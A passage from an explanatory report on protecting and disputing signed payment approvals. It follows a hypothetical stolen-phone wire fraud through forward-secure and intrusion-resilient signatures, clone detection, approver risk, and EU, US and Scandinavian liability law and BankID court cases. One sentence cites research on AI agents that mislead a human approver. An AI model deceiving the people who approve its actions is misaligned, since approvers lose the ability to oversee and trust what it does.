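Chen now has to store two secrets, and the protection depends on where they are. Just and van Oorschot suggest keeping one on the user's computer and the other on a hardware token. A thief then has to steal from two places, and the owner may notice the first theft before the second happens. If Chen kept *K* in an app on the same phone, a thief with the phone and its passcode might get both.

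The weakness of shared-key codes as evidence matters little here because the register can compute the code but can't produce *c* without Chen's signing key. The scheme can also survive a mathematical attack on Chen's signature algorithm, because the code uses different mathematics. This requires the register to sign its confirmations with a different algorithm from Chen's, or the attacker could forge those too.

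In a variation, the register doesn't have to keep anything secret. The approver picks a random seed, applies a one-way function to it 100 times and gives the register the result. With each signature, the approver sends the value one step further back in the chain, encrypted together with the signature. The register applies the function once and checks that it gets the value it already holds. Someone who copies the register's value can't work out the next one from it, and a thief who finds the seed runs out of values after 100 signatures.

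The second check can be non-cryptographic, such as the phone call Just and van Oorschot mention, in which the signer confirms having made the signature. A company could also use the payment system as the register and have it require two signatures from Chen, one from the phone and one from a security key kept in a desk drawer. This works with ordinary passkeys and would have stopped the disputed wire if the thief had only the phone.

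### Shared state that exposes a second user

The other version needs no second secret. The register and Chen's software both store the time of Chen's last confirmed signature, and the software sends that time with each new signature. If the time matches the register's record, the register replaces its record with the current time and returns a signed statement containing the new signature, the old time and the new time.

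Suppose Chen approves a payment at 10:00 on Monday 8 June, and at noon someone copies everything on Chen's phone. At 15:00 the thief signs a payment and sends "10:00" as the time of the key's last use. This matches the register's record, so the register confirms the forgery and stores 15:00. On Tuesday morning Chen's phone also sends "10:00", and the mismatch shows that someone else has used the key. If the thief intercepts Chen's request and changes the time to 15:00, the register detects no mismatch, but its signed reply contains the wrong time, so Chen's software raises an alarm. The WebAuthn counter also relies on a mismatch, but the service sends no signed reply that the owner's device could check.

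Chen can store the time next to the signing key, since a thief gains nothing by reading it. However, storing it there helps only against a copied key. If a colleague borrows the phone, signs a payment and puts it back, the phone records the new time, so Chen's next signature matches. To catch the colleague, Chen would have to keep the record on another device.

The alarm also comes after the bank has accepted the forgery, and Chen could trigger it on purpose by sending an old time to disown a genuine payment. Just and van Oorschot deal with both problems by adding a delay. Recipients wait for a cooling-off period of length *t* before they accept a signature, and the owner has to check in with the register at least once in every period of that length. For a signature made at time *s*:

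$$s - t \;\le\; \text{previous check-in} \;<\; s \;<\; \text{next check-in} \;\le\; s + t \;\le\; \text{acceptance}$$

The owner therefore checks in at least once between the signature and its acceptance, and finds any forgery in time. An owner who checks in and reports nothing can't credibly deny the signature later. In practice the cooling-off period has to be somewhat longer than *t*, to give a revocation time to reach the recipients.

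With a one-day period, the disputed wire would have left no earlier than 17:24:40 on 10 June, almost a day after Chen noticed the loss. The company would have lost about $329 in interest and would have had to extend its fifteen-minute requests. The check-in must use something that isn't on the phone, or whoever has the phone can check in for Chen. An approver who goes on holiday needs to have the key temporarily suspended. Just and van Oorschot accept that the delay is impractical for many purposes, but recommend it for mergers, property deeds and similar transactions.

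### Cloned keys and automatic alarms

In 2017, Milner, Cremers and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets*, asked when a system can be certain that somebody else is using a key. If it is certain, it can revoke the key at once, without waiting for a person to investigate. They therefore require that there be no false alarms:

$$\text{alarm about key } k \;\Rightarrow\; \text{someone had compromised } k$$

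No protocol can guarantee that every stolen key will be detected. A thief who copies a key and never uses it leaves nothing to detect. If the owner never signs again, a thief who behaves as the owner would have is also undetectable. Milner and colleagues prove that a verifier must keep a record of earlier exchanges to detect a stolen key with certainty, so an auditor who holds only a single receipt can't do it.

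A counter is the simplest kind of memory. Milner and colleagues mention a late 17th-century lock, made by the locksmith John Wilkes, that counted how often it had been opened. But an attacker can sometimes make two mismatched counters agree again. Suppose a thief uses Chen's key once, so that the payment system's count is one ahead of Chen's. If the thief can also impersonate the payment system, they can intercept Chen's next request and answer it themselves, which raises Chen's count by one to match the system's. If every message instead contains a hash of all the earlier ones, the thief can't repair the mismatch, because Chen and the payment system now have different message histories.

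Milner and colleagues also designed a protocol for smart cards such as the US military's Common Access Card. At each use, the card creates a temporary key pair and uses it to sign a commitment, which the server stores. At the next use, the card must reveal the public key that matches the stored commitment and sign a new commitment with the old temporary private key. Each genuine use therefore replaces the secret that the next use requires.

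If approvals worked this way, and someone cloned Chen's key at noon on Monday, the result would depend on who signed next:

- If Chen approves something on Tuesday morning and the thief tries at 17:24, the clone lacks the temporary key from the morning. The server detects it before accepting anything.
- If the thief signs first, the server accepts the payment, and the alarm comes when Chen next uses the phone.

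The researchers checked these properties with Tamarin. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the card and the server follow the protocol. A dishonest approver could clone their own key to cause an alarm, and a phone restored from an old backup would look like a clone. The alarm doesn't show which of the two users is the thief. Like the register's stored time, the protocol can't detect someone who uses the original phone.

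### A secret key that changes every month

Detection protocols don't protect approvals that Chen gave before the theft. *A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) describes a way to protect them. The public key stays the same, but at the end of each regular period, the device computes a new secret key from the current one by a step that nobody can feasibly reverse, then erases the old key. Each signature includes the number of its period.

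Libert, Quisquater and Yung (2007), in *Forward-Secure Signatures in Untrusted Update Environments*, set out the security definition as a game:

1. The attacker receives the public key.
2. The attacker may ask for signatures on any messages in the current period, and may move on to the next period at any time.
3. In some period *b*, the attacker breaks in and receives the current secret key.
4. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature for a period *j* earlier than *b*, on a message that the signer did not sign in that period.

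The scheme is forward-secure if no feasible attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning:

$$\Pr[\text{valid new signature for a period } j < b] \approx 0$$

A toy example with four monthly periods, April to July, shows how one public key can serve for all of them. The secret is a number. Each month the phone squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by 713, and erases the old number. The phone starts April with 60, and one more squaring after July gives the public key, 560:

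$$60 \;\to\; 35 \;\to\; 512 \;\to\; 473 \;\to\; 560$$

A June signature proves that the signer knows a number that becomes 560 after two squarings, without revealing that number. A May signature proves the same for three squarings.

Suppose a thief copies the secret in June, which is period 3. The secret is then 512, which lets the thief sign for June. Squaring 512 and dividing by 713 leaves the remainder 473, so the thief can sign for July as well, and for later months by repeating the step. To sign for May, the thief needs a number whose square leaves the remainder 512. Anyone can find 35 by trial because 713 is tiny, but a real scheme would use a number hundreds of digits long in its place, and finding the root would be as hard as factoring that number. The thief therefore can't sign for April or May in a real scheme.

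Under this scheme, the dishonest employee could not have used Chen's phone on 9 June to forge a May approval, because the phone would no longer hold the May secret. But the employee could still have back-dated an approval to 1 June, since the June secret covers the whole month. With daily periods, the earliest date the employee could have used is 9 June. The disputed wire would be just as doubtful as before, because someone signed it on the day of the suspected theft.

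The protection also ends when the key is stolen, even if the theft is discovered later. If someone secretly copied the key in April and Chen's company found out in June, the thief could have forged approvals for April, May and June.

The phone must also erase each secret on time. Libert and colleagues warn that an attacker who delays the clock on the signer's device may obtain a key that the device should already have erased. They describe a defence in which the device stores the changing key in a form that can't sign without a second factor, which the user supplies only when signing. The monthly update doesn't need that factor, so it runs automatically. The simplest version signs every message twice, once with the forward-secure key and once with an ordinary key that the software derives from the second factor each time. A thief who copies only the stored key can't sign for any period, and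 one who also gets the second factor still can't sign for past periods.

### Dividing the key between a phone and a home base

Forward security doesn't protect the periods after a theft, because the thief can compute the next secret as easily as the phone can. *SiBIR* (Itkis and Reyzin, 2002) prevents this with a second device, the home base. The phone signs on its own but needs a message from the base to move to the next period. For Chen, the base could be an office computer.

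Neither device stores the number that generates future secrets. The phone has one factor of it, *s*, and the base has the other, *b*. From time to time the base picks a random number *R*, divides its own factor by *R* and tells the phone to multiply by it. Leaving out the modular arithmetic:

$$s \cdot b \;=\; (s \cdot R) \cdot \frac{b}{R}$$

The refresh doesn't change the product of the factors, so signatures and the public key stay the same. An attacker who steals one factor before the refresh and another after it can't combine them to recover the private key.

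Itkis and Reyzin count a period as compromised if the thief has the phone's secret for that period, or if the thief stole both devices' secrets in an earlier period with no refresh between the two thefts. A thief who copies the phone's secret and then intercepts the base's next update message can also sign for the following period. The table applies these rules to the four months and assumes that nobody intercepts messages.

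| What the thief copies | Months the thief can forge: ordinary key | Forward-secure key | Intrusion-resilient key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone's secret, in June | April to July | June and July | June |
| The phone's secret in May and the base's in June, with a refresh in between | April to July | May to July | May |
| Both secrets in June, with no refresh in between | April to July | June and July | June and July |
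| Only the base's secret | There is no base | There is no base | None |

A copied key therefore stops working at the end of the period even if nobody has noticed the theft. Itkis and Reyzin suggest that if periods are shorter than the time a revocation takes, websites could do without certificate revocation unless someone broke into both devices at once. But if the thief has the phone, an automatic update would renew the thief's access, so the base should send July's message only after Chen has confirmed on another device that the phone is still in Chen's possession.

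The security proof relies on an assumption related to RSA and covers only attackers with certain restrictions, such as having to choose in advance which secrets to steal. Itkis and Reyzin knew of no attack by an unrestricted attacker but couldn't prove that none exists.

### A signature hidden inside another

If somebody calculates Chen's private key from the public one, as was possible with the weak RSA keys in some Infineon chips, all of Chen's past approvals become doubtful. *Signature-in-signature* (Błaśkiewicz, Kutyłowski and Słowik, 2021) proposes a way to identify the genuine ones afterwards.

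Their example uses Schnorr signatures, a type in which the device chooses a secret number *k* for each signature and combines it with the private key *x* and a hash *e*:

$$s = k - e\,x \bmod q$$

Normally *k* is random. In this scheme the owner gives the device a second, inner private key. The device signs the message with the inner key, encodes the result as a number and uses it as *k*. The visible signature passes the usual checks, and outsiders can't tell that it contains anything. The owner keeps the inner public key secret.

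Once *x* has leaked, a court can recover *k* from any signature:

$$k = s + e\,x \bmod q$$

The owner then reveals the inner public key, and the court checks whether *k* contains a valid inner signature. A forger who had only *x* would have used some other *k*, so the forgery fails this check. All disputed signatures, or at least their hashes, must be on record before the owner reveals the inner key, because from then on an attacker could try to break that key too.

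This would not help if a thief had used Chen's phone, because the phone would have added the inner signature to the thief's approval. It would also fail if the thief had extracted both private keys from the chip. The inner signature has to fit into a single number, so its key can be only about half as long as the outer key. With a 256-bit outer key like Chen's, the inner key would have about 128 bits, and breaking it would take roughly 2^64 steps. The weakest combination that Błaśkiewicz and colleagues list would take about 2^80. They call their paper a draft solution and say it would also need legal and procedural changes.

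### What phones and security keys support today

Today's phones and security keys don't offer forward-secure, intrusion-resilient or signature-in-signature keys for passkeys. Neither algorithm that Schrock prescribes for device-bound keys changes the private key over time. New designs aren't adopting such keys either. In Ganesan's November 2026 system, the approver still makes an ordinary WebAuthn signature so that authenticators need no changes.

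| Scheme | If someone copies the signing key | If someone uses the phone itself | With current devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second secret | Blocks the forgery | Blocks it, if the secret is elsewhere | Possible, with a second passkey on another device |
| Shared state | Raises an alarm at the owner's next signature | No alarm, if the state is on the phone | Partly, through the WebAuthn counter or additional software |
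| Smart-card protocol | Detects the clone, at the latest when the owner next signs | No alarm | Needs new software or firmware |
| Forward-secure key | Protects earlier periods | Protects earlier periods | Not available, but monthly passkeys come close |
| Intrusion-resilient key | Limits forgery to the period of the theft | The same, if the base stops sending updates | Not available |
| Signature-in-signature | Exposes forgeries, if the inner key is still secret | No help | Not available |

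A company can imitate forward security by enrolling a new passkey for Chen every month and deleting the old one from the phone. Someone who stole the phone in June would not find the May key on it. The registry would need twelve entries a year for each approver instead of one. The company would also have to trust that the deletion was complete, since a synced copy could survive on a tablet. If the security key had stored its encrypted private key with the company's website, the company would have to destroy that copy too.

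A company can also restrict what each key may approve. Just and van Oorschot discuss limiting the type and number of signatures, so that a thief has to steal the right person's key and can use it only a limited number of times. The payment system could, for example, accept Chen's key only for known beneficiaries and only three times a day. Ganesan's mandates similarly limit which services an agent may use, what actions it may take and when its authority expires. But the approver also signs the mandate with a passkey, so a thief who has that passkey could sign a broader mandate.

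### Telling the approver through another device

The easiest alarm to add is a message to another of the approver's devices whenever their key signs something. If the payment system had sent one to Chen's laptop at 17:24:40, Chen could have learned of the wire before noticing that the phone was gone.

In the example, however, the money leaves 22 seconds later, and the message is useful only if the payment waits. The approval doesn't expire until 17:36:05, so the payment system could hold the wire for ten minutes, until 17:34:40, without any change to the request. Chen could then have used a "stop" button on the laptop to block the payment during that time. The company also has to decide what happens if Chen doesn't respond. If the payment goes ahead unless Chen objects, a thief only has to choose a moment when Chen is in a meeting. If Chen has to confirm, the message becomes a second secret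 in Just and van Oorschot's sense, provided that the laptop has its own key or login.

People tend to stop reading such messages. Milner and colleagues note that users often ignore notices about their last login or can't remember when they logged in. Approving a $2,400,000 payment is easier to remember than logging in, but only if the company reserves approvals for rare actions. Kodathala and colleagues found that a second device gave no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the same machine, but they tested agents that mislead an approver, not thieves who have the approver's key.

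### Comparing the log with the approver's own record

A forged approval looks normal to everyone except Chen, who knows which payments were really approved. In Milner and colleagues' terms, only the person whose action should precede a signature can recognise one made without that action. Chen could therefore keep a separate list of approvals and compare it each week with the log's entries for Chen's keys.

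If Chen's list has four approvals for the week and the log has five, someone should investigate the extra one. This comparison works only if the list from the log is complete, and a dishonest operator could leave out the forged approval. The payment system's own record of the approvals it has used is a good cross-check, since a forged approval that moved money has to appear there.

A weekly comparison can leave a forgery undiscovered for up to seven days, so it serves mainly to stop further thefts. It can also produce evidence if Chen signs a statement every Friday that the listed approvals are genuine, which makes it harder for Chen to disown one of them later. Chen should sign that statement with a key on a different device, because a thief with the phone could otherwise confirm the forgeries too. If Chen signs without reading the list, the statement proves little more than a careless approval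 does.

### Two approvers and a shared cause

The disputed wire already needed two approvers, so a thief with Chen's phone still had to get the other approver's signature. The second signature gives less protection if both keys can be compromised for the same reason.

Suppose that each approver's key has a 1% chance of being in a thief's hands, independently of the other. All the figures here are illustrative, not measurements. The chance that a thief has both keys is

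$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

Now add a 0.5% chance of an event that compromises every approver's key at once. The chance becomes

$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0051 = 0.51\%$$

| Approvers required | Independent thefts only | With a 0.5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.50% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

A second approver reduces the risk by a factor of 100 if there is no shared cause, but by only about two-thirds if there is one. With a shared cause, a third approver makes almost no difference. Reducing the probability of that cause from 0.5% to 0.1% would help far more, lowering the risk with two approvers to 0.11%.

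A single problem could often compromise both approvers' keys. The approvers may have the same model of security key, rely on the same help desk for replacements, or keep their passkeys in accounts that one administrator controls. A break in ES256 would also expose both keys. Schrock counts the witnesses that monitor a log as independent only if they have separate administrators, key storage and points of failure, and the same test suits approvers. A company could give Chen and the second approver devices from different manufacturers and have different people enrol them.

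Spare approvers also add risk. Enrolling four people so that any two can approve keeps payments moving when one loses a phone, but it also lets a thief approve payments with any two of the four keys. There are six such pairs, so if each key has a 1% chance of being stolen, the risk from independent thefts rises from 0.01% with only two approvers to about 0.06%.

Just and van Oorschot also discuss threshold signatures, in which several people each hold a share of one signing key and a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign. A thief needs several shares, and in some versions the holders renew their shares regularly, which makes old stolen shares useless. But the scheme still relies on a single underlying key, which an attacker might compute directly from the public key. For approvals, separate signatures also have the advantage of recording which keys took part.

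None of this protects against approvers who work together. Schrock says that requiring different people does not prevent collusion or coercion, and that the receipts only make such fraud easier to trace to the keys involved. Adding approvers also doesn't help against a false display if they all view the request in the same software, as Bybit's three signers did. Schrock suggests drills for this, in which the company shows approvers who have agreed to be tested a payment that doesn't match the request and counts how many sign it.

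## Who bears the loss when an approver denies a signature

Suppose Chen's company had taken none of these extra precautions and the $2,400,000 is gone. Who bears the loss depends on statutes, contracts and, if necessary, a court's ruling. The company may tell its bank that nobody approved the wire and demand the money back. It may also claim damages from Chen or dismiss Chen. A court could find that the signature binds the company in its dispute with the bank without requiring Chen to pay anything.

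### When a signature counts as the signer's act

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Section 9, which the West Virginia Legislature enacted as *Attribution and effect of electronic record and electronic signature*, attributes an electronic signature to whoever actually made it. A party may prove who that was by any means, such as showing how effective a security procedure was.

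The bank could use the valid signature, the enrolment record and the user-verification flag as evidence that Chen signed. Section 9 doesn't require a court to treat that evidence as conclusive, and Chen could reply that the phone was missing. Even if the court attributes the signature to Chen, its effect depends on the context and on any agreement between the parties. An approver misled by a false screen did sign, so they can dispute only what the signature committed anyone to.

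The Arizona Legislature's *Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* also attributes the acts of a person's "electronic agent" to that person. That wording could help attribute agent-recon-7's proposal to the company that runs it, but it wouldn't attribute a thief's signature to Chen.

UETA leaves most disputes over wire transfers to Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If a company and its bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure for payment orders, and the bank followed it in good faith, the company generally bears the loss even from an order that nobody authorised. To avoid the loss, the company has to prove that the fraudster was not someone it had trusted with payments and did not get access or information from a source it controlled. If Chen's company had agreed with its bank to rely on signed approvals, the company would probably bear the loss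 when a thief used Chen's phone and passcode to approve a payment.

In the EU, the eIDAS Regulation forbids courts to reject a signature as evidence merely because it is electronic. It gives a "qualified" signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one, but that takes a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, and Chen's key has only an entry in a company registry. At best, Chen's signature is an "advanced" one. Sweden's supreme court, Högsta domstolen (2017), lists the four conditions for this:

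- the signature is uniquely linked to the signer;
- it can identify the signer;
- the signer can, with a high level of confidence, keep the signing key under their sole control;
- any later change to the signed data is detectable.

The sole-control condition concerns how the signing method works, so a court can't infer from it who held the phone at 17:24:40. Even if Chen's passkey met all four conditions, a thief who knew the passcode could have used it.

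A third approach is to give the signer duties. The United Nations adopted a Model Law on Electronic Signatures in 2001 as a template for national legislation. It covers commercial activities and does not override consumer protection law. Article 8 requires signers to take reasonable care of their keys. They must also warn anyone likely to rely on a key, without undue delay, once they know it has been compromised or know of circumstances that create a substantial risk that it has been. A signer who breaches these duties bears the legal consequences. Uganda's *Electronic Signatures Act* (2011) uses very similar wording.

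Chen discovered the loss at 17:30 and reported it at 17:40, which does not seem like undue delay. The money had left at 17:25, so reporting the loss immediately would not have saved it. An Article 8 claim would therefore have to rest on carelessness between 14:00 and 17:30, for example if Chen had left the phone in a meeting room or told a colleague the passcode.

### What a bank must prove under EU payment law

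When a customer denies authorising a payment, Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault. Even then, the recorded use of a card, code or other payment instrument is "not necessarily" sufficient to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. The bank must support an accusation of fraud or gross negligence with further evidence.

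The words "not necessarily" allow a judge to find a strong record convincing, especially if the customer's story keeps changing, but the bank can't win simply by producing a log entry. A receipt for Chen's approval is a much better record than a log entry that the bank wrote itself, but it is still a record of authentication, and the dispute is about authorisation.

PSD2 also generally caps what customers pay for an unauthorised transaction at €50, unless they acted fraudulently, intentionally or with gross negligence. After reporting the loss, customers owe nothing for later transactions unless they acted fraudulently, so they have a reason to report quickly.

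A new Payment Services Regulation is due to replace these rules. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December, and *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), so not before autumn 2028.

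The best-known change would give customers who pay a fraudster posing as their bank a right to a refund from the bank within 15 business days, subject to conditions. The law firm Freshfields notes that the bank would have to prove that the consumer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. PSD2's refund rules mostly exclude these victims because they authorised the payment themselves, though under a false belief. An approver deceived by a false screen is in a similar position, but the new right wouldn't cover a company whose approval app an attacker had altered, because it is limited to consumers and a particular kind of impersonation.

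### The Swedish BankID cases

No published court decision addresses a case in which someone denies having approved an AI agent's action. The closest disputes concern electronic IDs issued by Scandinavian banks. Sweden and Norway each have a system called BankID, which people use to log in, sign contracts and approve payments. Many holders use a secret code or password together with one-time codes from a small device.

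In February 2015, somebody used a Swedish woman's code device and personal code to log in to her internet bank and borrow SEK 30,000 in her name from the lender 4Finance. The money arrived in her account and then went to her son's. When 4Finance demanded repayment, she said someone else had taken out the loan.

The district court put the burden on 4Finance, which could not show that she had probably used the signature herself, and she won. The appeal court required her to offer evidence of misuse, and she lost. Högsta domstolen agreed with the appeal court and divided the question in two:

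1. The lender must show that the signing method met the standard of an advanced signature, and nothing may suggest a technical problem at the time.
2. The holder must then make it at least plausible that someone else used the signature without permission.

When a disputed signature is on paper, by contrast, the creditor normally has to prove that it is genuine. The judges treated electronic signatures differently because the holder can protect the code, knows whether anyone else has had it, and may know of signs that someone tampered with their computer. They also reasoned that the recipient needs to be able to trust the signature.

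The woman had reported fraud to her bank and the police, but the judges found her reports vague about this loan. She testified that she alone had access to the device and had never revealed the code, and there was no concrete evidence of malware. She had to repay the loan.

The camera recording of a thief, or a record of the phone moving across town, would make it easier for Chen to pass this test. A report made ten minutes after Chen found the phone missing also helps, though a person inventing an excuse could report it just as quickly. The Swedish case suggests that Chen's statement that the phone was missing might not be enough on its own.

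In Högsta domstolen (2021), a man had given his BankID and code to his partner so that she could pay his share of the household bills. She used it to borrow SEK 20,000 from Svea Ekonomi. Both lower courts ruled for the man because she had exceeded his permission. The supreme court ordered him to repay SEK 18,273 because, by handing over the ID without supervising its use, he had given the lender good reason to believe that an authorised person was signing.

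The judges treated theft differently. If someone steals the codes, tricks the holder into revealing them, or manipulates the system, the contract doesn't bind the holder, though the holder may still owe something for carelessness. The judges also limited how far a lender may rely on the ID. A small loan is an ordinary transaction, but for a large one, particularly with a consumer, the lender may have to check further. A wire of $2,400,000 is large by most standards, so under this reasoning a bank that phoned the company before paying would be in a stronger position than one that relied on the signatures alone.

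In a third case, a fraudster persuaded a man to reveal codes from his bank device, ordered a new BankID in his name and moved SEK 397,000 out of his account. This was an unauthorised payment, so the rules based on the EU payment directives applied. The man admitted gross negligence and accepted SEK 12,000 of the loss. According to the Högsta domstolen judgment, he claimed the other SEK 385,000 from his bank. The court's summary, *The BankID Fraud* (2022), describes his conduct as grossly negligent but not "particularly reprehensible", so the bank had to restore almost all the money. A careless payment customer in Sweden may therefore bear less of the loss than a borrower who can't explain how someone got the code.

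Finland has been harsher on the holders of electronic IDs in contract disputes. Bärlund (2023) writes in *Obehörig användning av e-legitimation och avtalsbundenhet i finsk rätt* that it isn't unusual there for the rightful holder to be bound by a contract that someone else signed by misusing the ID.

### The Norwegian cases and the later limit

Norway's supreme court (Høyesterett, 2020) decided a case in which a married couple had borrowed NOK 100,995 from Easybank with another man's BankID. A criminal court had convicted the couple. The bank accepted that the man hadn't taken out the loan but claimed damages from him for having made the fraud possible.

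The man ran several snack bars and kept his code device at one of them, in a bag in a cupboard drawer in an office area open to all his staff. He left it there during a holiday of three to four weeks. One of the fraudsters, an acquaintance, had access to the premises. Nobody knew how the couple had learned the password. They might have found it written down, watched him type it or recorded his keystrokes with a device attached to the computer.

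Easybank had to prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning more than 50%, that the BankID holder had been negligent. The judges did not find it more likely than not that he had been careless with the password. They criticised him for leaving the device unlocked while he was away, but considered this lapse too small to make him liable when compared with Easybank's decision to lend a large sum on a BankID alone. Further checks by the bank would very likely have prevented the fraud.

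He had lost in the two courts below. The bank paid about NOK 1.25 million in legal costs over a loan of NOK 100,995, so an ordinary holder who loses in the first court needs support to appeal. According to slides from a University of Oslo seminar on other BankID cases, 17 victims had no lawyer, and the court held 16 of them liable. Judges had treated writing down the password as negligent even for a 93-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. Cases that reach court are not a random sample of BankID fraud, but the figures suggest that the burden of proof protects people less when they have no lawyer to argue it.

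The judges in the 2020 case also thought that keeping a code device at home would normally count as reasonable care, and that a holder need not lock it up every time they leave their desk. But a holder should not leave it for a long time where others could use it unnoticed. Chen was without the phone for three and a half hours, which falls somewhere between these situations, and a court would want to know where Chen had left it.

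Norway has since limited what holders can owe. Under the bill that Høyesterett described, the bank generally bears the loss from a misused electronic signature. The holder pays up to NOK 450 if they could have discovered the misuse beforehand, and up to NOK 12,000 if they were grossly negligent. Kjørven and Christoffersen, two law professors at the University of Oslo, write in *Misuse of Electronic Identification (eID)* (2025) that the limits apply to financial services and came into force in 2023.

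Payment customers already had some protection. In the Supreme Court of Norway's *A bank customer was not liable for the entire loss* (2022), a woman gave her BankID password and codes to a caller she believed worked for her bank. Her agreement forbade her to reveal them to anyone, including the bank and the police, but the court still held the bank liable for NOK 153,240.

Courts are much less lenient with people who lend their ID to someone they know. *Liability for misuse of BankID* (Supreme Court of Norway, 2026) summarises a judgment of 17 June 2026 about a man who had knowingly given his partner his code device, password and identity number. She took out consumer loans in his name. He knew that she had money problems and gambled, yet he did not check his finances for a long time. The judges found him at least grossly negligent and held him liable for the whole loss. Unlike Easybank,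 the lender had followed normal control practices. The new limits didn't apply because the loans were older than the law.

The telephone frauds have little bearing on approval keys, because a fraudster can ask for a one-time code over the phone but can't get a passkey signature that way. The cases in which a partner or acquaintance used the real device are closer to Chen's, though not quite the same. They suggest that a court would ask whether Chen had shared the passcode before asking about the signature algorithm.

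### When the approver is an employee

Most of the protection described above is guaranteed only to consumers. In the Chen case, the bank's customer is the company, and PSD2 allows a bank and a business customer to agree that Article 72 and the limits on liability won't apply. Kjørven and Christoffersen report that Norwegian banks often do this. The standard business terms of DNB, Norway's largest bank, exclude the bank's liability for unauthorised payments when the customer was negligent, even if the negligence was not gross. Kjørven and Christoffersen also expect no significant improvement for companies from the new EU regulation.

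A company that starts using signed approvals should read its bank agreement before anything goes wrong. If the agreement treats every correctly signed order as the company's own, the company may recover nothing from the bank, even with better evidence that Chen lost the phone.

Contracts other than payments may follow different rules. If a thief uses a company representative's BankID without the representative's involvement, Kjørven and Christoffersen argue that the company isn't bound, because the signature is a forgery. If the representative wanted the deal and let an assistant enter the codes, the company is bound as if the representative had signed.

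The company's claim against Chen is a separate matter. Chen used the key for the employer's benefit, on terms the employer chose, and never stood to gain from the wire. Many countries restrict what an employer can recover from an employee for an ordinary mistake. In Sweden, for instance, the employee pays only if there are exceptional reasons. Intentional fraud is different, and deliberately ignoring a rule against sharing passcodes might be too.

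The bank could try to sue Chen for negligence, as Easybank sued the snack-bar owner. Kjørven and Christoffersen point out that criminals can use one representative's ID to run up liabilities of tens or hundreds of millions of kroner, and they consider it disproportionate to make the victim bear such losses. They read Norway's liability limits as protecting private individuals whose ID is misused in financial services, even when the transaction involves a company. So if Norwegian law applied and treated Chen's passkey as an electronic signature, the bank might recover no more than NOK 12,000 from Chen, while the company's own loss would have no such limit.

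### Should an approver pay unless theft is proved?

Under strict liability, approvers would bear any loss from a valid signature made with their keys, whether or not they were at fault. The best argument for this is that approvers control the things investigators find hardest to see. Chen chooses the passcode, decides who may borrow the phone and is usually the first to notice that it is gone. Someone who will have to pay for a theft has a reason to guard the phone and report it missing at once.

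Strict liability also removes the reward for lying. Suppose a person regrets a transaction and considers blaming a thief. Let *L* be the loss they would avoid, *p* the chance that others believe them, *F* the penalty for a false denial and *q* the chance of exposure. The expected gain is

$$pL - qF$$

A signer can't gain by lying if denials never succeed (*p* is zero), but can if liability is limited. For example, if a grossly negligent victim pays at most NOK 12,000 of a NOK 100,995 loan, a borrower who really signed would save NOK 88,995 by passing for such a victim. With a 20% chance of success, the lie is worth NOK 17,799 on average. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the penalty must exceed NOK 177,990 to make lying unattractive. The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why a system with generous limits on liability needs good investigations. In the 2026 case, the Norwegian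 judges also cited deterrence and trust in electronic IDs as reasons not to reduce the man's liability.

But an approver controls only part of the system. Chen could not have found the flaw in Infineon's chips that evaluators missed for 14 years. Chen also can't stop a company administrator from adding a second key to the registry, and can't inspect the code that draws the approval screen. Charging Chen for such failures wouldn't make them rarer and could make them more common, since the organisations able to prevent them would no longer pay for the losses.

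Høyesterett quoted a similar argument from the Norwegian ministry that proposed the limits. Lenders can do far more than an individual to prevent misuse, and can spread the remaining losses over many customers. They could, for example, send a confirmation to the applicant's registered phone number before paying out. A lender that releases money within minutes makes fraud easier.

The size of the loss also weakens the case for strict liability. Few employees could pay $2,400,000, so most of the loss would fall on the company or the bank under any rule. Chen would probably be about as careful with the phone if liability were capped at three months' salary as if it were unlimited, and Chen's colleagues would be more willing to serve as approvers with the cap.

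A sensible rule would assign each loss to the party that controlled its cause. Approvers would be liable, up to a limit, for sharing a passcode or reporting a loss late, and without limit for fraud. The company would bear losses from careless enrolment and from the devices it chose, and the operator would bear those from a false display. Sometimes nobody can find out which failure occurred, so the contract should also specify who pays when the cause is unknown. Between a bank and a large company, either could reasonably bear that loss if both knew the rule when they set their prices. An employee shouldn't carry that risk, because employees have little power to negotiate.

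### What an investigator would collect

Chen's company and its bank could learn a good deal more than the receipt contains, but the evidence is scattered.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The phone, with its settings and unlock history | Whoever finds it | Whether a passcode was enough, and whether malware was present |
| The phone's location and connections | Apple or Google, the mobile network, Chen's own account | Whether the phone was near Chen at 17:24 |
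| Door records and camera footage | The employer or the building's owner | Where Chen was, and who took the phone |
| Enrolment record, attestation and backup flags | The company, or the operator on its behalf | Whether the key was really in Chen's phone |
| Old signed heads of the registry | The company and the bank | Whether someone added a key or changed a date |
| Earlier receipts with their counters | The operator, or the company's auditor | Whether the signature fits the key's history |
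| The app version, display template and delivery log | The operator | What the screen should have shown, and which device opened the request |
| The issued random value and the status checks | Whoever runs the payment system | When the request began, and whether a revocation was on file |
| An outside timestamp on the signature | The bank, in the earlier example | The latest possible time of signing |
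| The agent's inputs and activity log | The company or its AI supplier | Who or what caused the agent to propose the wire |
| The second approver's device and account of events | The second approver | Whether both saw the same payment, and whether they spoke |
| The record of the call at 17:40 | The company's security desk, and Chen's memory | How soon and how precisely Chen reported the loss |
| The owner of the receiving account and later transfers | The receiving bank, and the police | Who gained from the wire |

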